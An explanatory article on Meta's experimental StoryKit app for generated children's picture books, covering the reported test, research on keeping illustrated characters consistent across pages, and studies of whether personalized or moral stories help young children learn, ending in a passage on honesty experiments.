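# StoryKit, Meta's test of an AI app for personalized children's stories

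## What StoryKit is and what Meta has said about it

StoryKit is an experimental phone app from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A parent chooses a character, a setting and a lesson, and the app generates a complete children's story with illustrations, narration and music. The story is personalized, meaning that it is tailored to one child by name, likeness, interests, reading level or chosen lesson. Meta released the app in only a few countries as a limited test, which lets a company see how people respond before it decides on a wider release.

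Meta released StoryKit quietly. 9to5Mac, a news site covering Apple, found it in the App Store and reported it on 21 July 2026. In *Meta testing StoryKit, an AI iPhone app that creates ‘personalized children’s stories’*, Hall gave the app's full name as "StoryKit: personalized stories". He noted that it was available in the Mexican App Store but not the US one, and inferred that Meta was testing the idea in one region before deciding whether to launch it more broadly.

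A Meta spokesperson soon confirmed to the technology news site TechCrunch that the company was testing StoryKit in a handful of countries to gauge how parents respond, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The spokesperson described the app as a way to use AI to create personalized, imaginative storybooks for children. It has safety filters (automatic checks that block or change unsuitable requests or results) and no social networking features, and Meta restricts it to people aged 18 and over. The Indian Express reported that Meta would look at parents' response before deciding on a wider launch and had not announced when, or if, one would come.

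Almost everything known about StoryKit comes from that short statement and Meta's App Store description. Journalists who covered the app in the following days relied mainly on these two texts, and none of them describes making a story with it. Stuff (2026), a technology magazine, pointed out that readers could try it by connecting to the Mexican store. The description below therefore presents the app as Meta does.

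### Making a story

The parent starts by creating a character, either by describing one in words or by photographing a toy or person for the app to recreate as a figure in the story. In the store description quoted by NDTV, Meta refers to a photo of the child's "favorite toy or person". Jha (2026), in *Meta tests StoryKit AI App for personalised children’s bedtime stories*, similarly wrote of a child's favorite person or toy. Digital Trends and India TV, the latter in *Meta testing new AI StoryKit app*, understood that the photo could also show the child, who would then be the hero of the book, and Meta's quoted wording does not rule that out.

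The next step is the setting. Examples in the reports include an enchanted forest, a distant galaxy, an underwater world and a magical kingdom. According to Jha, parents can select a setting or describe their own, so this step seems to accept free text as well as a menu choice.

Last, the parent picks a lesson. Nearly every account mentions kindness, courage and empathy, and India TV also mentions friendship. No reporter gives the complete list or makes clear whether a parent can type in a lesson that isn't on it. Meta says the parent can work such values into a story "without it feeling like a lecture".

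A parent could, for example, photograph their son's favorite stuffed rabbit, choose an underwater setting and ask for a story about courage. StoryKit supplies the text, pictures, narration and music, so parents "don't need to write a single word", as Meta puts it.

None of the July reports mentions a way for parents to enter the child's age or reading level, choose the story's length, or correct sentences and replace pictures before the child sees the book. The app may well allow some of this, but Meta's public description, as far as reporters relayed it, does not cover it.

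Hall lists four forms in which the finished story can appear:

- **Picture book.** The reader swipes through illustrated pages on the phone while a recorded narration and a musical score play.
- **Audiobook.** The story plays as sound alone. Meta suggests this for the car, for bath time or for the minutes before sleep.
- **Read aloud.** The phone displays the full text and the parent does the telling.
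- **Printable PDF.** The parent prints the book on paper, as a keepsake that the child can scribble on or take to bed.

The app narrates the picture book and the audiobook. In the read-aloud version, the parent reads the story from the phone. A printed copy can be read without a phone.

Finished books stay in what Digital Trends calls a private library inside the app, and stories the parent has downloaded work offline. None of the reports suggests that a parent can make a new book without an internet connection.

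The app is free, and Digital Trends reports that Meta says it has no advertising, in-app purchases or social features. As described, it therefore brings Meta no direct income during the test. Without social features, Jha explains, users cannot post stories publicly, follow other accounts or meet other users in a feed. Parents can still share printed copies, and Meta, in describing the PDF, imagines the child showing it to friends.

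### The programs that generate the book

Meta describes what StoryKit produces but says very little about how it works. Apps of this type generally combine several programs, each with its own task.

A *prompt* is the instruction that a person or another program gives to a generating program, usually in ordinary words. It can be as short as "a story about a brave rabbit". In an app built around menus, the user often doesn't see the full prompt. The developer writes a long instruction in advance about things like tone, length and forbidden subjects, and the app inserts the user's choices into it.

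A *language model* is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it by having it make these predictions on large amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers after each attempt so that its predictions improve. To write a story, the trained model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again from the longer text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different stories.

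An *image generator* makes a picture from a written description, a reference picture or both. Developers train it on large collections of mostly captioned images, from which it learns how words correspond to shapes, colors and styles. Many generators start from random visual noise and remove a little at a time until a picture that fits the description remains. A reference picture gives the program something more specific to match. In the example above, the photograph would show details of the rabbit, such as a bent ear or a missing button, that the parent might not think to describe.

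*Synthetic speech* is speech that a computer produces from written text. Developers train the program on recordings of people talking and the matching transcripts, and it learns how to pronounce words and where to pause or add emphasis. Newer systems sound less flat than older ones because they can vary their tone to suit a passage, which is presumably what "expressive narration" means in Jha's account. None of the reports gives the number of voices in StoryKit or their languages, which would be useful to know because Meta is testing the app in Mexico.

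Hall calls the music original, and Jha writes of an original musical score. Their reports don't establish whether a program composes a new piece for every story or the app selects from a stock of recordings that Meta commissioned.

### Where the app was available

Mexico is the only test country named in the July reports. Hall and Digital Trends both say the app was not available in the United States. Meta refers only to select countries, and Jha writes that the company has not disclosed the full list.

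Reports conflict on whether the app exists for Android phones. Stuff says StoryKit is available only for iPhones, and Hall and Digital Trends call it an iPhone app. Jha found that the App Store page lists Meta Platforms as the developer and shows an iPhone version, and he reported no confirmed timeline for an Android one. But StoryKit also has a listing on Google Play, the main Android app store, which none of these articles mentions.

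The two can be reconciled, because a page in an app store does not prove that anyone can install the app. *Meta announces twelfth new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that IRL, another Meta experiment that serves as a guide to local events, already had a live App Store page on 1 December 2026, but the page gave a launch date of 27 April, almost five months away. The safest reading is that Meta ran the July test on iPhones and that the status of an Android version is unclear.

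### What Meta has not disclosed

The test includes Mexico, but the other countries, the number of families taking part and the planned length of the test are unknown.

Meta has not named the models that write, illustrate and narrate the stories. Hall and India TV both mention Muse Spark, which replaced Meta's older Llama models earlier in 2026 and now powers AI features in WhatsApp, Instagram and other Meta products. They mention it as background to the company's AI plans, and neither reports that StoryKit runs on it. Muse Spark would be a natural choice for the text, but that is a guess.

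Digital Trends reports Meta's claim that StoryKit has content filters, safety guardrails and PIN protection. Meta has not explained what the filters look for, or whether they check the parent's request, the finished text, the pictures or all of these. It also has not said how often they miss something, or whether the PIN locks the whole app or only the part where a parent creates stories. The PIN's scope has some practical importance because the App Store rates this adults-only app 4+, according to *A Meta AI már esti mesét is tud olvasni a gyerekednek*, a Hungarian report by PCWPlus.

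Meta has not said how long it keeps the photos that parents upload. PCWPlus notes that the app's privacy label, the developer's statement in the app store of what data an app may collect, includes photos and videos. The label does not cover when Meta deletes them.

Meta has released no findings from the test. No figures are public on how many parents tried StoryKit, how many stories they made or whether they came back to make another. The company also hasn't said what response from parents would lead it to launch the app more widely.

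## How software turns three choices into an illustrated, narrated book

Meta has not published how StoryKit turns a character, a setting and a lesson into a finished book. Several research teams have published designs for systems that do much the same job, and these designs show the steps involved and which steps tend to go wrong.

Meta has not named the models either. Some summaries of the July coverage say that StoryKit runs on Muse Spark, but the report by Hall on which they draw does not. Meta did have its own suitable image generator by then, Muse Image, which it released on 7 July 2026, two weeks before 9to5Mac reported on the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) says the model works with Muse Spark to plan a picture before making it, and can blend several photos into one image, for example by placing a pet in a famous painting. Turning a photographed toy into a storybook character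 is a similar task. However, the announcement does not mention StoryKit, and neither model would account for the narration or the music.

StoryKit may well use several models, possibly from more than one company, as AdaptED Stories does. Enkhjargal, Lalwani and Salam of New York University Abu Dhabi developed this web app to help special-education professionals write stories that prepare autistic children for everyday situations. A Google model writes the text, an OpenAI model makes the pictures and an Amazon service reads the story aloud, according to their paper, *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026).

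### From an outline to finished pages

A storybook program usually starts with an outline of what happens on each page. *AutiHero* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this and the later steps in unusual detail. Parents of autistic children use the AutiHero system to make stories about a particular behavior, such as taking turns. The outline is mostly fixed in advance. The story introduces the child and the place, presents a challenge, offers a choice between good and bad behavior, and shows the consequences of each. The language model fills in this outline with the people, places and interests the parent has entered. The fixed outline makes the lesson hard to miss, but it also makes the stories similar, and five of the 16 parents who tried AutiHero for two weeks asked for more variety in how the stories were built.

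A language model then generates the text of each page. The developers of AdaptED Stories published the instruction their app sends to the model, which includes many details that a short menu can leave out. Besides the topic and the child's age, it specifies a length of about 200 words unless the user sets another, in three to five paragraphs, with sentences of roughly six to ten words. The model must return only the story, with a blank line between paragraphs and no headings or comments. The format is strict because the app has to divide the answer into scenes and request a picture for each.

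AutiHero then uses a readability formula and a list of word levels to check the draft, and simplifies any page that is too difficult. Because the system writes in English and the families were Korean, it also translates the story. Its developers corrected 190 translated pages by hand, and for each new story the program gives the translation model the 22 most similar of those pages as examples. StoryKit's test in Mexico presumably calls for stories in Spanish, which the app could write directly or translate in this way.

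Page text makes a poor instruction for an image generator. For example, "At last he was brave enough to go in" leaves out who "he" is, what he looks like and what he is entering. AutiHero has the language model write a separate description of what each picture should show. The model also lists the people, objects and places in the story and assigns them to scenes, including ones that the page doesn't mention but a reader would expect to see, such as a friend who arrived on the page before. It describes how each one looks, using the parent's photo if there is one. The image generator receives the scene description, the descriptions of everyone and everything in the scene, and any pictures of them.

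AutiHero takes one to two minutes to generate the text and about two more to generate the illustrations. Parents revised the title or text in 58 of the 218 stories they made, often because a word sounded wrong in conversation or out of place in a children's book.

Narration is comparatively simple, since the program can send the finished text of each page to a speech service. AdaptED Stories offers two childlike voices and can slow them down for children who need more time. In a test, seven special-education practitioners rated the voice's clarity and engagement 3.71 out of 5 on average, the lowest of the study's 13 ratings. Several thought the voice sounded robotic, although one was impressed that it pronounced the name Ziyad correctly. Speech services can easily mispronounce names, and a personalized story may repeat one on every page.

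Music is harder to describe from published work because AutiHero and AdaptED Stories don't include it. A program could have the language model label the story's mood, such as calm or adventurous, and then choose a matching recording. It could also use that label to prompt a music generator, which would produce a new score for each book, but each score would also need to be checked.

Layout needs no AI. The app puts each page's text and picture into a template and attaches the sound. StoryKit's four formats could all come from the same stored material. The audiobook needs only the sound, the read-aloud version only the text, and the PDF the text and pictures. AdaptED Stories added a PDF export after early testers asked to print their stories, and later testers wanted to adjust the text size and picture placement on the printed page.

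### Why characters change from page to page

*Character consistency* means keeping a character recognizably the same on every page of a book. It is difficult because most image generators make each picture separately. *ELECT* (Miraj, Joarder and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the fact that every picture starts from its own random noise. Nothing the program drew on page 2 carries over to page 3 unless the developer provides a way. Otherwise, the written description is the only link between the pictures, and many different rabbits fit the words "a gray stuffed rabbit with a bent ear." The left ear may bend on one page and the right ear on the next.

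One remedy is to train the generator on the character. Developers collect several pictures of the rabbit and adjust some of the generator's internal numbers until it reliably produces that rabbit. A common technique, LoRA, saves time by adjusting only a small set of numbers. Miraj and colleagues acknowledge that the likeness can be strong, but every new character needs its own training run. That suits a publisher with a long series about one rabbit better than a parent who has one photo and wants a story before bed.

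Grigore and Spînu (2026), in *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation through Identity Memory*, combined this training with reference pictures and an automatic selection step. Their program makes several candidates for each page and gives every candidate a score:

score = 0.5 × identity + 0.4 × attributes + 0.1 × prompt

Identity is the candidate's similarity to a stored numerical description of the character, attributes are listed features such as clothing and colors, and prompt is the match with the scene description. The program keeps the candidate with the highest score and then updates the stored description, M:

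new M = 0.85 × old M + 0.15 × E

E is the numerical description of the chosen picture. E's small weight lets the stored description adapt to new poses and lighting without changing much in response to one odd picture.

In tests on six cartoon characters, similarity to the reference character rose from 0.706 with the image generator alone to 0.848 with the full system. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the program selects pictures partly by the same kind of similarity. But similarity also rose, from 0.461 to 0.629, when measured with a different model that played no part in the selection. Human characters were generally easier to keep consistent than a fox and a robot, which may be a problem for an app that invites parents to photograph toys.

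A quicker remedy is to give the generator the same reference picture for every page. Three practitioners each tried an early version of AdaptED Stories for 24 hours and reported that the protagonist's appearance and the drawing style changed between scenes. The developers then had the app make a cartoon likeness of the child from a photo when the user creates the child's profile. The app reuses this likeness in every picture to keep features such as skin tone, hairstyle and face consistent, and can also use it in later stories. AutiHero also turns photos of people into drawn portraits and uses them as references.

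Two therapists later reviewed 21 stories from AdaptED Stories and rated the pictures 4.83 out of 5 on average for consistency across scenes. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only two reviewers and no ratings of the same stories before the change. Most of the remaining errors involved things the likeness does not cover. In a story set in a supermarket, one scene was inside and the next outside. A page about lions roaring in the distance showed no lions, and in a story about playing with friends, the hero stood in the middle of the room while two other children played.

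ELECT, a system by Miraj and colleagues, makes its own reference pictures of a story's characters because it has no photo to start from. It first drafts every scene from the text alone. It then cuts the recurring characters out of the drafts, discards the ones that look unlike the rest, and selects the clearest remaining picture of each character as the reference. Finally, it makes all the scenes again with those references. On 20 stories of 50 pictures each, this raised a score for character similarity by 0.100, to 0.833. The score for how well the pictures fit their text fell from 0.352 to 0.327, because a reference pulls every picture toward one fixed appearance, regardless of the scene.

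The choice of reference also mattered. Even after ELECT had discarded the outliers, a randomly selected reference gave a similarity of 0.807 and the worst-scoring one gave 0.791. In an app that starts from a parent's snapshot, a toy that is blurred or partly hidden in the photo could cause problems throughout the book.

The third approach needs neither training nor a photo. In *One-Prompt-One-Story*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) join a description of the character and the descriptions of all the scenes into one long prompt, a method they call 1Prompt1Story. The part of an image generator that converts the prompt into numbers encodes each phrase in the context of the others. If "a watercolor of a cute kitten" comes before "in a garden" and "sitting in a basket", both scenes refer to the same kitten. To make a given page, the program strengthens that page's part of the prompt and weakens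 the rest.

In the kitten example, joining the prompts reduced the average distance between the scenes' numerical descriptions from 71.25 to 46.42. On its own, this step kept the kitten recognizable but let traces of one scene's background appear in another. Liu and colleagues added two corrections, one that separates the current scene more cleanly from the others and one that ties the character's features more firmly to its description.

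When a book has several characters, the image generator also has to give each feature to the right one. *LogiStory*, a paper from March 2026, compares programs on the story of the three little pigs. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 was good at editing reference pictures, so it kept characters and style more consistent than the paper's own system, but it mixed up the pigs' clothes. Two Google models left things out of some pictures or drew them with the wrong features. Newer generators have since appeared and may do better.

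### Gemini Storybook

The closest well-documented product to StoryKit is Gemini Storybook, which Google added to its Gemini app on 5 August 2025. The user describes a story in ordinary words, and Gemini makes a ten-page book with pictures and narration. The launch announcement, *Create personal illustrated storybooks in the Gemini app* (Yawili, 2025), gives the example of a parent who wants to teach a seven-year-old to be kind to his little brother and asks for an elephant as the main character because the boy loves elephants. That request contains a character and a lesson, two of StoryKit's three choices. Users can also add photos, documents or a child's drawing, and choose a style such as claymation, crochet or pixel art.

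When the feature launched, Gemini first showed a preview of the text and offered to turn it into a storybook (9to5Google, 2025). The book then opened beside the chat, where the user could ask for changes. The user could also have it read aloud in a higher or lower voice.

According to Google's *Gemini Storybook* page, the feature currently works in more than 45 languages, though narration is available in only some of them. People can print a book from a web browser or share it through a public link. As with StoryKit, users must be over 18. They cannot edit the text directly, but they can ask in the chat for a funnier story or a watercolor style, and Gemini makes a new version with all new images.

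This is a serious limitation for small corrections, because a parent who likes nine of the pictures and wants to fix the tenth has to replace all ten and hope the new ones are as good. Google's pages contain no test results, and Notebookcheck found inconsistent pictures and strange sentences in the books. The main published measurements come from a research project that aimed to solve the editing problem.

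### StoryState

Sarkar, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *StoryState*, argue that edits go wrong because programs like Gemini Storybook keep no separate record of what is in the story. The characters' features, the setting and the contents of each page exist only implicitly, in the prompt and in the finished pictures. StoryState, which they published in February 2026, adds such a record, the *story state*, and generates the text and the pictures from it. They write it as

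S = (C, W, {S_i})

C is the character sheet. It holds each character's name, role and lasting visual features, along with any reference pictures. W is the world, which consists of the drawing style, the tone, and the recurring places and objects. S_i is the record for page i, where i runs from 1 to N, the number of pages. It contains a short description of the scene, the characters in it, specific visual requirements such as "TV on the left", and links to the page's text and picture.

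Suppose that a parent photographs a stuffed rabbit named Pip and asks for a ten-page story about courage in an underwater kingdom. The state might look like this:

| Part of the state | Contents |
|---|---|
| C | Pip, the hero: gray stuffed rabbit, bent left ear, yellow scarf; the parent's photo as a reference |
| W | Watercolor, gentle tone, coral palace, dark cave, lantern fish |
| S_1 | Pip arrives at the gates of the coral palace |
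| S_3 | Pip hides behind a rock at the mouth of the cave |
| S_8 | Pip swims into the cave to find a lost seahorse |
| S_10 | Pip and the seahorse return to the palace |

Several *agents* create and maintain the record. Each is a language model with a fixed task and permission to read or change it. The Planner turns the parent's request into an outline with a scene and a list of characters for every page. The State Manager builds C and W from the outline. If the outline refers to "Pip", "the rabbit" and "the little hero" in different places, the State Manager recognizes them as one character. It also records rules that hold throughout the book, such as that Pip always wears the yellow scarf.

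A text agent then writes the words for each page. The Prompt Writer converts the state into a shared prompt, P_0, which describes Pip and the style, and a prompt for each page's picture, P_1 to P_10. An image generator makes the pictures from these prompts using the 1Prompt1Story method. After an edit, the Consistency Critic compares the new page with the state, and with neighboring pages if necessary. It suggests a correction if the scarf has turned green or the rock has disappeared.

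Now suppose the parent wants Pip to hold a glowing shell on page 3. StoryState makes the change in four steps:

1. The State Manager adds the shell to S_3 and leaves C, W and the other page records alone.
2. The text agent rewrites the words on page 3, and the Prompt Writer rewrites P_3.
3. The image generator makes a new picture for page 3.
4. The Consistency Critic checks the new page, and the program makes it again if it accepts a correction.

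The other nine pages keep their old words and pictures. This is safer than making them again, even from nearly the same prompt, because each attempt could change Pip a little. If the parent asked for a red scarf instead, the State Manager would change C, the Prompt Writer would revise P_0, and the program would replace every page that shows Pip's scarf.

An edit to one page can still make it inconsistent with the others. If Pip holds a glowing shell on page 3 but has empty paws on page 4, a child may ask where the shell went. The parent would have to request the shell on the later pages too, or ask for the story to explain why Pip put it down.

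The lesson is also easier to lose than the scarf, because the state doesn't record courage separately. Only the order of the scenes conveys it, when Pip hides on page 3 and then enters the cave on page 8. If the parent finds the hiding scene too sad and replaces it with a cheerful one, every picture can still be correct, but the story loses the fear that Pip was supposed to overcome. The critic checks features, objects and layout, so it could easily approve the change. Sarkar and colleagues list a richer record of the narrative as future work.

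### How StoryState performed

Sarkar and colleagues tested StoryState on 192 ten-page storybooks. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, wrote the stories from a main character, a visual style and a short outline, and the researchers prepared several requests per book to change individual pages. They compared StoryState with 1Prompt1Story and Gemini Storybook, then removed parts of StoryState one at a time to see what each contributed.

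| System | Consistency | Pages changed per edit | User turns per edit | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Storybook | 0.89 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| StoryState | 0.83 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 74 |
| 1Prompt1Story | 0.78 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 96 |
| StoryState without the state | 0.78 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 95 |
| StoryState without single-page regeneration | 0.83 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 132 |
| StoryState without the critic | 0.81 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 75 |

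StoryState changed about a third as many pages per edit as 1Prompt1Story and took 22 seconds less. Without its written state, it performed almost the same as 1Prompt1Story, which is good evidence that the state produces most of the benefit. When it could not regenerate single pages, one edit changed nearly the whole book. Removing the critic barely affected the numbers, but Sarkar and colleagues saw more errors in the pictures' characters and layout, especially after several edits in a row.

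Sarkar and colleagues left Gemini Storybook out of the editing tests because it does not support repeated edits to single pages. It would probably have done poorly, since Google's description says a new version replaces all ten images. Its 0.06 lead in consistency may reflect the quality of Google's image generator more than any advantage in how it plans a book, because StoryState uses a different generator. The researchers designed StoryState to work with any generator that accepts prompts, but these results don't show how it would do with a stronger one.

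They also showed books from all three systems to 100 non-experts familiar with illustrated books. Asked which was most consistent, 36% chose StoryState, 34% Gemini Storybook and 30% 1Prompt1Story. Asked which system offered the most control over editing, 48% chose StoryState, 47% 1Prompt1Story and 5% Gemini Storybook.

In a group this small, a gap of one or two percentage points is weak evidence of a real preference, but clearly hardly anyone thought Gemini Storybook gave them the most control. The near tie between StoryState and 1Prompt1Story is more surprising, because 1Prompt1Story changed many more pages. Perhaps people notice whether they got the change they asked for and pay less attention to the other pages. The paper doesn't make clear whether participants edited the books themselves or only judged the results, which could matter a good deal for a question about control.

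### What similarity between neighboring pages leaves out

The consistency scores in this test come from CLIP, a model that converts pictures into long lists of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. Sarkar and colleagues compared the lists for each pair of neighboring pages using cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. They then averaged the results.

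This lets a computer score hundreds of books without human help, but the comparison covers the entire picture. If Pip swims from a dark cave into a bright palace, the score may fall even though Pip looks the same. Two pages set in the same cave can score high even if Pip looks slightly different in each. The child who owns the toy would spot a missing button at once, but the button is only a tiny part of the image.

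Comparing only neighboring pages can also miss gradual change. Pip's ears could get a little shorter on every page, so that each pair of pages looks alike but the rabbit on page 10 is noticeably different from the one on page 1. Comparing every page with the original photo would catch this. It would also catch a book with the same wrong rabbit on ten pages in a row, which would get a high neighbor score.

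The consistency score does not measure variety, so ten copies of one picture would receive a perfect score. Sarkar and colleagues noticed that 1Prompt1Story's characters had a limited range of poses and actions, a fault that does not lower the score. The score also does not measure whether a picture fits the words beside it.

The test stories were fairly undemanding, judging by the samples in the paper. Most of the samples follow a single character, and several repeat the same five scenes, so a phoenix rises from the ashes on page 1 and again on page 6. Some characters are easy to draw correctly, such as a zebra with black and white stripes, which looks much the same in any competent drawing. A family's own stuffed rabbit would be harder because it has to match one particular object. A sample fox with green eyes and a red scarf is closer to what a parent would ask for.

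The user study gives another reason for caution, because Gemini Storybook scored 0.11 higher than 1Prompt1Story on the computer's measure, but only slightly more people called it the most consistent. Grigore and Spînu found a similar mismatch. They expected similarity scores to fall in stories with more difficult scenes, but the scores rose slightly, even though the characters visibly changed in the hard example they examined. They suggest that such models match pictures more easily when the descriptions are richer and the characters more distinctive, and they warn that the scores do not always agree with what people see.

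A character can also look the same in every picture but lose its personality. *Trait Collapse in Text-to-Image Generation*, a study from November 2026, tests whether image generators show a character's traits through its behavior from scene to scene. With Nano Banana, a Google image generator, a prompting method designed to bring out personality made individual pictures fit the character better, but consistency across scenes fell slightly. The study therefore recommends measuring both instead of relying on a single consistency score. A story about courage needs some of this variation. Pip should look frightened outside the cave and determined on the way in, and a program that chose pictures only for their similarity would tend to avoid that change.

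## Whether a personalized story or a chosen lesson helps a child learn

StoryKit is based on the ideas that children get more from a story made for them and that a story can pass on a value a parent has chosen, such as kindness. Psychologists have tested both ideas with ordinary books, usually separately. Some experiments found effects, but most of these were modest, and the researchers usually looked for them only minutes after the story.

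### Five kinds of personalization

The word "personalized" covers at least five different changes to a story.

| Kind | Example | In StoryKit, according to the July reports |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The hero has the child's name | Not mentioned, but probably possible in a written description of the character |
| Likeness | The hero looks like the child or the child's toy | Yes, from a photo of a toy or person, possibly the child |
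| Interests | A child who loves rockets gets a story set in space | Indirectly, through the character and setting |
| Reading level | A three-year-old gets shorter sentences than a seven-year-old | Not mentioned |
| Lesson | The story is about courage because the child is afraid of the dark | Yes |

Each of these changes would help in a different way, if it helps at all. A familiar name or face might catch the child's attention, a favorite subject might make the child want to hear the story, and an easier text would make it possible to follow. Choosing a lesson requires no information about the child. A library book about sharing also has a lesson, but StoryKit lets the parent ask for one on the evening it seems necessary.

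### Printed personalized books

Publishers were selling personalized books on paper before language models could write a usable story. As Scientific American's *The Educational Power—and the Limits—of Personalized Children’s Books* explains, the publisher writes one story with gaps, and the parent supplies the details to fill them. For a book from the company I See Me, the parent picks the hero's name, gender, hair color and skin tone, and adds the child's date of birth and photograph. The company then prints a single copy. Some titles are for occasions such as a death in the family or the arrival of a pet.

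Publishers of personalized children's books claim that the books teach empathy, raise self-esteem and encourage a love of reading. In an opinion piece, a researcher who has studied such books for about ten years agrees that children find them highly engaging but is more doubtful about these other benefits.

A printed personalized book has the same plot for every buyer and changes only the inserted details, so an editor can check the plot once. StoryKit generates the plot too, which gives parents far more choice, but nobody at Meta reads the story before the family does.

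The fixed plot also makes printed books easier to study. A researcher can prepare two copies that differ only in the child's name and attribute any difference in learning to the name. Two generated stories would usually differ in plot, length and vocabulary as well. The experiments below used fixed stories, so their results apply only roughly to an app like StoryKit. Adults' ratings of generated stories, such as the therapists' scores for AdaptED Stories, can't replace experiments because they measure the book's quality, not what a child learns from it.

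### From the story to the child's behavior

Suppose that Leo, who is four, keeps hitting his little sister. His parents make a story about a rabbit called Leo who learns to be gentle, and they read it to him at bedtime. For the story to reduce the hitting, four things have to happen:

1. Leo pays attention to the story, ideally more than he would to another book.
2. He understands that it is about being gentle, and not just about a rabbit.
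3. He applies this to his own sister, including when he is angry with her.
4. He goes on doing so in the following weeks.

Personalization is mainly supposed to help with attention, while the choice of lesson matters for the later steps in learning. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a child can love a book and ask for it every night without changing how he treats his sister.

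### Attention, new words and talk

There are good reasons to expect personal details to help. The National Literacy Trust (2017), a British reading charity, cites experiments in which people remembered words better after answering questions about how the words related to them personally. It also cites evidence that people recall words better when the subject interests them.

Natalia Kucirkova, of the University of Stavanger and the Open University, has led much of the research on whether personalized books help children learn. *An empirical investigation of parent-child shared reading of digital personalized books* (Kucirkova, Gattis and colleagues, 2021) summarizes her earlier experiments with printed books and reports a new one with digital books.

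In one of the earlier experiments, a researcher read individually to 35 British kindergartners, who were about three years old on average. Some of the books contained the names of the child and the child's friends, and matched books did not. The children said "me", "myself" and "I" more often during the personalized books. In work published the same year, Kucirkova and two colleagues also found that children scored higher on tests of new words that came from personalized text.

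The choice of comparison book may have increased the measured benefit of personalization. In one study, Kucirkova and colleagues deliberately gave the non-personalized book a hero whose tastes differed from the child's. If a child liked playing with cars, the hero liked something else, such as dolls. Children might do worse with that book because its subject bores them, and an ordinary book on a subject they like might work as well as the personalized one.

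The 2021 experiment did not repeat the gain in vocabulary. Twenty-six mothers read a 12-page digital book with their three- or four-year-olds. Four pages featured the child's name, a photo of the child hugging the mother, the child's favorite toy and the child's favorite breakfast. Another four showed stock photos of strangers, and the last four were filler. The researchers put four difficult words on the personalized pages and four on the pages about strangers. Each mother and child read the book three times over two visits a week apart, and the child then had to pick the right picture for each word from a set of four.

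On average, the children got 1.11 out of four words right from the personalized pages and 0.76 from the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing among four pictures would give an average of 1, so the children seem to have learned almost nothing from either kind of page. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against personalization.

The personalized pages also had nouns and adjectives ("culinary", "copious", "foundation" and "carpenter"), while the pages about strangers had verbs ("escorting", "ascending", "departing" and "embracing"). A picture of a carpenter is probably easier to recognize than a picture of departing. How much mothers and children talked did not differ significantly between the two kinds of page either.

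*Impacts of a Personalized Book Giveaway Intervention in Low-SES Households* (Mendive, Placencio-Castro and colleagues, 2023) reports mixed results from a larger experiment in Chile. The researchers recruited 198 families, with children averaging 33 months old, through childcare centers serving low-income areas. They randomly assigned 81 families to receive a personalized book, 63 to receive a comparison book and 54 to a control group. After two weeks of repeated reading, parents with the personalized book were more likely to say that their child had a favorite book. Their children also talked more while reading, took more conversational turns and more often connected the story with their own lives.

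However, the comparison group scored higher than the personalized group on a questionnaire about the child's interest in books. A personalized book may interest a child in that book without increasing their interest in reading. Mendive and colleagues tested only one personalized title, so they could not tell how much of the benefit came from the personal details and how much from the story.

Together, these experiments make it fairly believable that a personalized book gets a young child talking, but the evidence that the child learns more words from it is less consistent.

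A possible drawback of the extra talk is that much of it is about the child. Kucirkova and colleagues found that more than half of the pronouns the children used in the 2021 experiment referred to themselves. That figure covers the whole book, though, and small children relate almost any page to their own lives. One boy found letters from his name in the text on a page about a stranger's breakfast, and a girl looking at a picture of a woman drinking tea said that she herself ate waffles.

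For a lesson about empathy, the subject of the conversation matters more than its length. In another study, Kucirkova and Tompkins compared how 40 American mothers and their three- to five-year-olds talked about emotions. They mostly discussed their own feelings when talking about shared memories, and somebody else's when reading a book. A book about the child may shift the conversation toward their own feelings, and so give the child less practice at imagining how another person feels.

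According to the Scientific American article, children reading personalized books talked mainly about their own feelings and experiences, while their parents said more about the other characters. The article suggests the parents may have been trying to balance the conversation. It also says it is important for children and adults to take part in making the book. Leo could choose the toy and pose it for the photograph, but the app needs only three choices, so the family has less to do than if they made a book at home.

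### Understanding the lesson

Scientific American describes an experiment by Kruse and colleagues that tested the combination StoryKit offers, a personalized story with a moral. Preschoolers heard a story about sharing that included their own name, a story about sharing that didn't, or a story about something else. The children who heard their own names did no better at understanding the moral or acting on it. According to the article, differences among the children may have hidden a small effect, but the results don't seem to strongly support adding a child's name.

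That experiment personalized only the name. A photograph of the child's favorite toy, or a plot close to something that happened at home, might work better. These details could also distract the child from the moral, for example if the child keeps looking for the toy.

A child may also be too young to follow a story. In a pilot study for *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), many three-year-olds did not understand the short stories about honesty, so the researchers tested only five- and six-year-olds. If StoryKit has no setting for age or reading level, a parent of a three-year-old may have to try a story to find out whether the child can follow it.

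Following the plot is also easier than extracting the lesson. Sai and colleagues checked comprehension with questions such as why a boy's father had punished him. A child can correctly answer that the boy lied about some walnuts without connecting this to anything they have done themselves. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* that children often struggle to work out how a story's lesson applies to real life.

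### Honesty after a story

Most experiments on whether children apply such lessons concern honesty, because researchers have a convenient way to test it. The experimenter asks a child to guess toys from their sounds. The first toys are easy, such as a duck that quacks. The experimenter then puts down a new toy, tells the child not to peek and leaves the room for a minute while a hidden camera records. This toy plays music unrelated to what it is, so listening doesn't help, and most children turn around to look. When the experimenter returns, she reads a story and then asks whether the child peeked.

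Lee, Talwar and colleagues tried this with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014). Each child heard "Pinocchio", "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", "George Washington and the Cherry Tree" or, as a control, "The Tortoise and the Hare", which isn't about lying. In total, 198 children peeked.

Only the Washington story significantly reduced lying. This was unexpected, because the other two are far more dramatic. Pinocchio's nose grows whenever he lies, and a wolf eats the boy who raised false alarms. Washington admits cutting down his father's tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth.

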